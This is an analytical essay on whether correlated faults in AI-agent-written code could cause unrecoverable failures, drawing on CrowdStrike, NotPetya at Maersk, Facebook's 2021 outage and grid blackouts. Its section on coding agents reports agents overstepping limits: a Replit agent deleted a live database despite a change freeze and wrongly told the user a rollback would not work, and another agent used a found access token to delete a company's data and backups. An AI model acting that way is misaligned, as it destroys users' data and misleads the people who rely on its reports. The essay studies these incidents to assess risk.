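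Despite this laborious work, recovery was fast. By 24 July, more than 97% of the computers that usually run the affected program were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By 29 July the figure was about 99%. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) suggests that almost no computers were still missing. These figures count computers, not flights or operations, but they show that thousands of organisations can repair the same fault at the same time, partly by hand, in less than two weeks.

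This is strong evidence that a correlated failure is not automatically a catastrophe. Uniformity even helped, because one short set of instructions worked for every machine. Skeptics could add that agents may make software less uniform. A company can now have an agent write its own version of a library instead of installing the one everyone else uses, so a fault in the shared library won't affect that company.

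But several things made the recovery easier. CrowdStrike knew within hours which file was responsible, and deleting it did not damage anyone's data. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of Windows machines had crashed, so most technicians had working computers, telephones and electricity while they repaired the crashed ones. CrowdStrike said this particular failure could not happen again. But according to SC Media UK, Hans de Vries of the European Union's cybersecurity agency said attackers had learned that "one mechanism" had started the entire process.

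### Shared habits in programs that share no code

AI agents can independently write the same mistake into many programs that share no files. No vendor then has a list of the affected programs, and no single patch works for all of them.

Programs that use random numbers often start from a fixed number, called a seed, so that other people can reproduce their results. The choice of seed is a harmless example of how easily a habit spreads. Any number would do, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 entries to data science contests. Among entries with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to 92% by May 2026.

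The wording of the code had also become more alike, in details such as variable names and the commands for loading data. But Burtch found no similar convergence in how contestants approached the problems, which supports the skeptics. He attributes this to people still telling the AI which method to use and leaving only the details to it. Contestants also have a strong reason to stand out. A manager who asks an agent for a working payroll program leaves far more decisions to it, and Burtch expects more convergence when people delegate the method as well.

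Some of those neglected details matter much more than a seed. Suppose agents usually write programs that retry one second after a payment service fails to respond. If the service stops briefly, thousands of unrelated programs will contact it every second and may overload it as it restarts. Retrying after one second is reasonable for a single program, so a reviewer who looks at only one has no reason to object.

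Some direct evidence shows that agent-written programs share flaws. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that models repeat their characteristic security flaws across unrelated kinds of application, so someone who knows which model wrote a program can partly predict its weaknesses. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same three office tasks, such as sending e-mails to a list of customers. An AI reviewer found 17 types of flaw in the nine programs, and nine of those types appeared in the work of all three models. The sample is tiny, and the study had no human-written programs for comparison, so we can't tell whether office workers or professional programmers would have done better.

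The year 2000 bug also came from a shared habit, and people repaired it, but they knew in advance what to look for. An agent's habit may be harder to find, even after the first failures, because the same misconception can look different in each program, as it did in the contest problem with 16 patterns of failure.

Once somebody has identified a mistake, an agent can also check thousands of programs for it much faster than the teams of the 1990s could. This helps only if the agent can recognise the mistake.

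Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why it might not. He considers an AI that writes code and another that reviews it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is

(average rate of flaws × average rate at which the reviewer misses them) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the same places where the writer tends to make them. Suppose one task in ten is hard. On hard tasks the writer makes a mistake 50% of the time and the reviewer misses 80% of mistakes. On easy tasks the figures are 1% and 10%. On average the writer errs on 5.9% of tasks and the reviewer misses 17% of mistakes, so someone who multiplied the averages would expect a flaw to escape on 1% of tasks. The true figure is

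(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 4.1%

or four times as many. Ghanem argues that models trained on the same code will tend to have the same hard tasks, even if different companies sell them. He presents this as a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured it for AIs that write, defend and test the same software. He also notes that people can restore independence with checks of a different kind, such as a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. However, a proof doesn't help if the specification itself is wrong.

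### How fast a habit can spread

A shared mistake is most dangerous if it reaches many programs before anyone notices it. Programmers' habits used to spread slowly, through textbooks and colleagues, and the practice of storing years as two digits took decades to become a worldwide problem. A company can release a new AI model to all its customers in a day, and a mistake the model tends to make could then soon appear in many of their programs.

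The defect behind Microsoft's November outage went unnoticed for four months. At September's rate of about 99 million a month, projects on GitHub accept nearly 400 million pull requests from agents in that time. If one model wrote a quarter of them and made the same subtle mistake in one of every 10,000, and the mistake went unnoticed for four months until the first failure, about 10,000 changes would contain it by then.

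A quarter is a reasonable assumption. Claude Code alone accounted for half of the commits (saved changes) that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* could attribute to particular agents between December 2025 and April 2026. The count excludes agents that leave no signature in the code, so Claude Code's true share may be lower, and its users can choose between several models. Many pull requests are also trivial or belong to projects that nobody depends on.

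Organisations can slow the spread by releasing changes in stages and by using more than one model. CrowdStrike began releasing its rule files in stages after the outage. But staging catches only faults that show up during the trial period. The mismatch behind CrowdStrike's outage had been on customers' machines for months before a file triggered it, and a trial of the program during those months would have missed it.

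Researchers could find out how common such faults are by searching public code for a mistake that agents are known to make, such as the one about circles. They could then check which of the affected programs are in use and whether one event could trigger the mistake in all of them. Until someone does this, premise 3 is reasonable for the typical failure, which one organisation will notice and repair, but unproven for the rare failure that affects many organisations at once.

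## Whether recovery would still work after a correlated failure

A fault can stop millions of computers at once and still be easy to reverse, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Recovery requires an intact copy of whatever the fault destroyed, working repair tools, people who understand the system, and enough time to finish before the damage becomes permanent. A correlated failure is much more dangerous if it removes one of these as well as stopping the service.

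### An intact copy

In June 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program into the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk's former head of information security, Adam Banks, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that only eight of the 3,492 computers in its Copenhagen office still worked.

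The malware also wiped Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that record who the users are and what each may log in to. The controllers were spread across many offices and backed each other up, so Maersk could safely lose any one of them. Bekker (2018) explains in *Bekker's Blog* that nobody had planned for losing them all at once. Staff telephoned data centres around the world until they found one controller that a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it. Bekker places it in Ghana and Banks in Lagos, Nigeria. Maersk collected the hard drive by company jet, and technicians rebuilt the network from it.

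Banks estimates that the drive saved Maersk up to four weeks, which suggests that the company would have recovered without it, only later. Maersk could still restore data from backups because the malware had not infected its mainframes, Linux servers or main storage network. People often credit a power cut with saving the company, and one technician thought at the time that without the controllers "we can't recover anything". BTW Media reports that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while Banks says the business needed three months to get fully back online.

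Maersk's mistake was to count copies without asking whether one event could destroy them all. Suppose a company keeps three copies of its data, and each has a 1% chance of being unusable when the company needs it. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single fault reaches every copy, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000. A fourth copy on the same network would hardly reduce that risk, but a copy on a disconnected machine would reduce it.

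South Korea's government lost data because one of its systems had no backup. On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at its data centre in Daejeon took down 96 systems, of which 95 had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that G-Drive's storage was too large and slow for an external backup.

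The fire destroyed about 858 terabytes of files belonging to 125,000 users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. The interior ministry believes that final reports survive, because officials also filed them in a separate approval system. The personnel ministry, which reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive, lost far more. Overall, the permanent loss was smaller, and the state kept working. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported that 450 of the 709 disrupted services were running again by 23 October.

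Agent-written code could leave organisations without intact copies of their data even if there were no fire or attacker. Suppose agents tend to write backup scripts that report success without checking whether the saved file can be read. Thousands of organisations could then have unusable backups and not find out until they needed them. No case on that scale is known, but coding agents have already deleted both data and its backups at individual organisations.

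### When coding agents delete data

In the best-known case, from July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told him a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that the AI Incident Database preserves. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

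In three cases from 2026, the owners had no usable backup that they could see:

| Case | What the agent did | State of the backups | What the owner got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, February | Destroyed the database, servers and network of a course website | Deleted together with the database | Everything, after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April | Deleted the storage volume of a company that serves car rental firms | On the same volume, and apparently gone | Everything |
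| A hobbyist's application, July | Overwrote the live database while installing another program | None | Nothing from the provider |

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, describes using Terraform, a tool that keeps a list of the servers and databases it manages. The list was still on his old laptop, and without it Terraform began building duplicates of what already existed. He stopped it and told the AI agent to delete the duplicates. The agent unpacked an archive containing the old list, then ran a command that destroys everything on the list, which now described the real website. The agent had earlier advised him to keep his projects separate, but he overruled it to save a few dollars a month.

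His daily snapshots disappeared with the database. Amazon's support staff found one that he could not see from his own account and restored it, including a table with 1,943,200 rows of course answers. While he waited, he thought through a recovery plan for the course then running, but without that snapshot the data from older courses would have been lost permanently. Fortune (2026) quotes his conclusion that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

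Tom's Hardware confirmed that Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, recovered all the data an AI agent had deleted. Earlier, TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* had reported that PocketOS was left with a three-month-old copy and was rebuilding bookings by hand from payment records and e-mails. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case a data centre fails, and it now delays every deletion for 48 hours.

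That delay didn't help the hobbyist three months later, because the agent had overwritten his data instead of deleting it. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux (2026) wrote that re-entering everything would take hours or days. Railway's automated support first told him that his plan included backups, then said that it did not and declined to restore anything.

Grigorev and PocketOS both got their data back because their providers could still reach copies that the customers could no longer see. Amazon's staff spent much of a day on Grigorev's case, and he paid extra for a faster reply. If the same mistake hit 100,000 customers in one night, the hidden copies might still exist, but most customers would wait far longer for someone to find them.

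More systematic evidence gives skeptics good support. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Only 1,372 of these episodes damaged a system, and the damage was easy to reverse in about 99% of those (all but 11), although the logs rarely show whether anyone reversed it. An AI model judged the severity, and it agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. In the 11 serious cases, the damage was usually outside the code, for example in a published release or a live service.

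*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) starts from 199 publicly reported incidents. Of these, 72 caused real harm, most often data loss (32 cases), and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Neither this catalogue nor *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which holds 487 records, can be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody reports sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

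Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 incidents offline and ran five current models on them. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard identified in the incident report. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the hazard was a set of tests that used the live database, and the models wiped it in about half of the runs. So models from four different companies make the same mistakes when they meet the same hazards. But the hazard has to be present in each system where a model is working, which is why these deletions have so far happened one at a time. A warning that described the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models.

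### Repair tools that still work

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's engineers lost the tools they needed to repair their network. During routine maintenance, someone ran a command to measure spare capacity, and it disconnected all of the company's data centres from each other. A checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's address servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, then withdrew from the internet automatically because they could no longer reach the data centres. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours.

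Facebook's engineers normally made repairs over the network that had just failed, so the company had to send people to the data centres. Security measures meant to keep intruders out slowed them down. Once they restored the connections, they brought services back gradually, because a sudden jump in demand could have caused new crashes and power problems. Facebook had practised losing a whole region and credited those drills with the smooth restart, but it had never practised losing the whole network.

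Maersk had similar trouble. Its telephones used the same network as its computers, and the index of what was on each backup was on an infected server. Banks sent his assistant to write down phone numbers on paper. Later he wanted to send a clean copy of the software to every office on USB sticks, but no shop had enough, so he used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte instead. That worked because those companies' networks were still running.

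A team that relies on a coding agent to repair software needs the agent's provider, an internet connection and usually a code-hosting site. If a shared fault stopped both the provider's service and the team's own programs, the team would lose its usual means of repairing them. An organisation can prepare for this cheaply with a separate network for emergencies, printed instructions, and at least one set of tools that runs without an outside service, but it has to do so before the failure.

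### People who understand the system, and enough time

Banks had about 2,000 technology staff at Maersk and brought in 10,000 more from Deloitte and IBM. He also borrowed cloud engineers from companies that the malware had not hit. If ten companies of Maersk's size had needed the same help in the same week, they would have competed with each other to bring in 100,000 outside staff.

In the payroll example, suppose a country has 5,000 technicians who can rebuild a payroll system, and each rebuild takes one technician ten days. If 50 employers lose their systems, each can have ten technicians and finish in a day. If 20,000 employers lose theirs, the rebuilds require 200,000 days of work, which would take all 5,000 technicians 40 days even with perfect coordination. A single repair that worked for every employer would make recovery much faster, as it did for CrowdStrike's customers. However,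 programs that share a mistake but no code may each need a different repair.

Agents may also reduce the number of people who can help. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers relied on agents to understand and check code as well as write it. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Abdelwahab says Railway's customers used to be mostly engineers, but many now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience.

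None of this measures whether a team could rebuild its system without an agent. A company could test this by breaking a copy of the system and asking staff to repair it without the agent, then comparing that with how well they repair code they wrote themselves. Without such tests, it would be wrong to assume that agents have made teams much less able to recover. Many organisations understood their software poorly long before agents existed, as they found when they prepared for Y2K.

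How long people can wait for a system to be restored depends on what they can do without it. After the Daejeon fire, South Korea's disease control agency could not use its normal reporting system until 28 October. Doctors reported the most dangerous infections through a telephone hotline, and the agency collected other reports with temporary online tools. Kwon, Kang and colleagues report in *Maintaining infectious disease surveillance during a national IT outage* that the restored system's totals closely matched the temporary ones. These workarounds gave technicians a month to restore the system. In a power failure, patients on ventilators would have only as long as the hospital's generators had fuel, so electricity is the hardest test of whether a society has enough time to recover.

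### Restarting a power grid

A power station needs electricity for its own pumps, fans and controls, so most stations cannot start by themselves after a total blackout. Operators begin with the few that can, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. These send power to a larger station so that it can start. Operators reconnect customers in small groups, because generators slow down when demand rises faster than supply and may then shut off automatically. Operators can join two restarted areas only when their alternating currents are synchronized.

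The operators also need telephones and working switches at the substations. Both run on batteries that typically last hours rather than days, so a restart gets harder the longer it takes. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators restored it in less than a day, with help from neighbouring grids. They would have had less help if those grids had failed too.

Operators can do much of this work without control software. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. But the attackers had also made some communication devices useless by overwriting their built-in software, and the control centres were still not fully working two months later.

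Recovery takes much longer if the software has damaged equipment, which can happen when it controls a machine that can be run past its physical limits and no independent safeguard stops it. Wood mentions Stuxnet, the computer worm that made uranium centrifuges in Iran spin until they destroyed themselves. In a 2007 American government test, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it out of step. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, and restoring the software from a backup does not shorten that time.

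An ordinary bug could cause physical damage on a national scale only if it sent damaging commands to many sites and got past the protective devices at each one. Johansmeyer notes that physical damage has been scarce even when attackers were trying to cause harm. This is fairly good evidence that accidental damage on that scale is unlikely, as long as the protective devices do not share the fault.

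The software that runs power stations also changes slowly. Utilities keep control equipment for decades, buy it from different manufacturers and often have to test and document each change before they install it. A mistake that coding agents began making this year would therefore reach different plants at different times, if it reached them at all. Operators could learn of the problem from the first plant to fail. However, there are fewer manufacturers than this variety might suggest, since six to eight companies made the main control systems in the late 1990s. Newer devices at the edge of the grid, such as solar inverters and car chargers, can also receive updates over the internet. A bad update that switched off a million of them at once could unbalance the grid without changing any certified software in a power station.

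There is no good public measure of how much agent-written code has entered control systems. Utilities and their suppliers keep most of their code private, so counts from public GitHub projects are little help in estimating the share. Caution and regulation probably keep it low for now.

### How societies have coped with long blackouts

In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer asks whether a cyberattack on the grid could cause civil unrest, and compares the 2015 attack in Ukraine with two larger blackouts that weren't caused by attacks. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, many of them for 29 hours or more. The economic loss was under $10 billion, and there was little looting. Hurricane Ida caused a much longer blackout in Louisiana, during extreme heat and the Covid-19 pandemic. More than 80 people died directly or indirectly from the storm, but no unrest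 followed.

Johansmeyer also cites a count of 34 major blackouts worldwide between 1965 and 2015 that lasted more than 100 hours, most of them caused by natural disasters. In every case, people outside the affected area could send food, fuel and repair crews. The comparison is therefore good evidence that societies withstand regional blackouts, but much weaker evidence that they would withstand a failure that hits every region at once.

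He attributes the 2003 blackout to damage to a power line in Ohio, but software also contributed. A race condition, the kind of timing fault that caused the Therac-25 overdoses, had stopped the local utility's alarm program, so the utility's operators received no warnings as one line after another failed. When the main server crashed, the backup took over with the same stalled program and crashed about 13 minutes later. A common-mode fault had therefore disabled both servers. Operators still restarted the grid, because the fault had not damaged the power stations or the software needed to run them.

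The closest anyone has come to attacking a power grid's ability to recover was in Ukraine in April 2022. According to Johansmeyer, the attackers hoped to cut off power to about 2 million people and used malware designed to hinder its restoration. The attack failed, so nobody knows how long the blackout would have lasted. Johansmeyer doubts it would have lasted a week, since the equipment would probably have been undamaged.

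### Whether agents would help with the repair

Agents can also make repairs much faster. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which AI systems had to find and fix software flaws without human help. Ghanem reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organisers and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and repaired 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. If thousands of systems failed at once, repairs at that price could make up for a shortage of technicians, and the models available in December 2026 are considerably stronger than those used in the contest.

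An agent can't repair systems it can't access. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), a study of real incidents that a team worked on with an agent, concludes that lack of access held the agent back more than poor reasoning did. A company could give its agents wider permissions for emergencies, but wide permissions allowed an agent to delete PocketOS's data. It would be safer to let the agent read everything but make changes only to a copy until a person approves them.

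Agents also handle their own mistakes unevenly. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied what coding agents did after a decisive error. In 82% of the failed recoveries, the agent kept working to no effect, for example by repeatedly repairing the wrong problem. When an attempt lasted much longer than a typical successful one, the agent had usually misdiagnosed the fault. A supervisor could therefore use the length of an attempt to decide when to stop the agent and reconsider.

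A repairer built on the same model as the writer might share its blind spots. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

share of the writer's own flaws that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted flaws that it misses

A ratio of 1 means that the checker is no worse at finding the writer's flaws than anyone else's. In the earlier example, where one task in ten was hard for both models, the checker missed 17% of flaws overall but 69% of the writer's, a ratio of about 4. Ghanem also cites research which found that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, buying the repairer from another company will help less than it does now.

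However, repairing code after a failure is easier than reviewing it beforehand, because the repairer has an error message, the time of the crash and often the exact input that caused it. A reviewer has to suspect a flaw in code that looks normal. In the experiment with 48 programs, many agents made the same geometry mistake. An agent that believed its formula was right would probably approve the code in a review, but it would have good reason to doubt the formula if it were shown an input for which the program gave an absurdly large circle. The shared blind spot matters most for faults that give no such signal, such as slightly wrong pension contributions.

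People can also use tools that don't depend on any language model. A program that checks every memory access will report an invalid one no matter who wrote the code, and a rollback works even if nobody understands the fault.

### What an unrecoverable failure would require

For a fault in agent-written code to cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, all of the following would have to happen:

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
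|---|---|---|
| Many separately written programs contain the same mistake | Observed | Experiments with coding agents, though not in essential services |
| One event triggers it in many essential systems at once | Plausible | CrowdStrike's update did this with a single shared program |
| The fault destroys the backups or damages equipment | Observed in single organisations | Maersk's domain controllers; the snapshots at DataTalks.Club |
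| The fault also disables the tools for repair | Observed in single organisations | Facebook in 2021; the Ohio utility's alarm servers in 2003 |
| Too few people or agents can rebuild the systems in time | Plausible | Maersk needed 10,000 outsiders; nobody has tested teams without their agents |
| Workarounds and outside help run out before the repairs are done | Without evidence for a whole society | Regions have coped with blackouts of a week or more |
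| Essential functions never return to their former level, even years later | Without evidence | No software failure has come close |

The table leaves out Wood's condition that the software can counter what people do. One of his readers commented that this condition might not be necessary if too many things went wrong at once for people to handle. Similarly, 20,000 copies of a payroll bug could occupy every technician in the country.

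A long list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is when the conditions tend to occur together, as these do. A long blackout, for example, stops repair tools, keeps technicians at home and uses up the fuel that the workarounds need. Suppose the first three conditions have already happened. If each of the other four had a 10% chance given those before it, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. If the links between them raised each chance to 50%, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

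The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a society can replace software that it can't repair. People ran hospitals, banks and power stations before they had computers. If every payroll program in a country were beyond repair, employers could pay flat advances while programmers wrote replacements. The loss would be permanent only if the failure did lasting harm to the people, equipment or institutions needed to rebuild.
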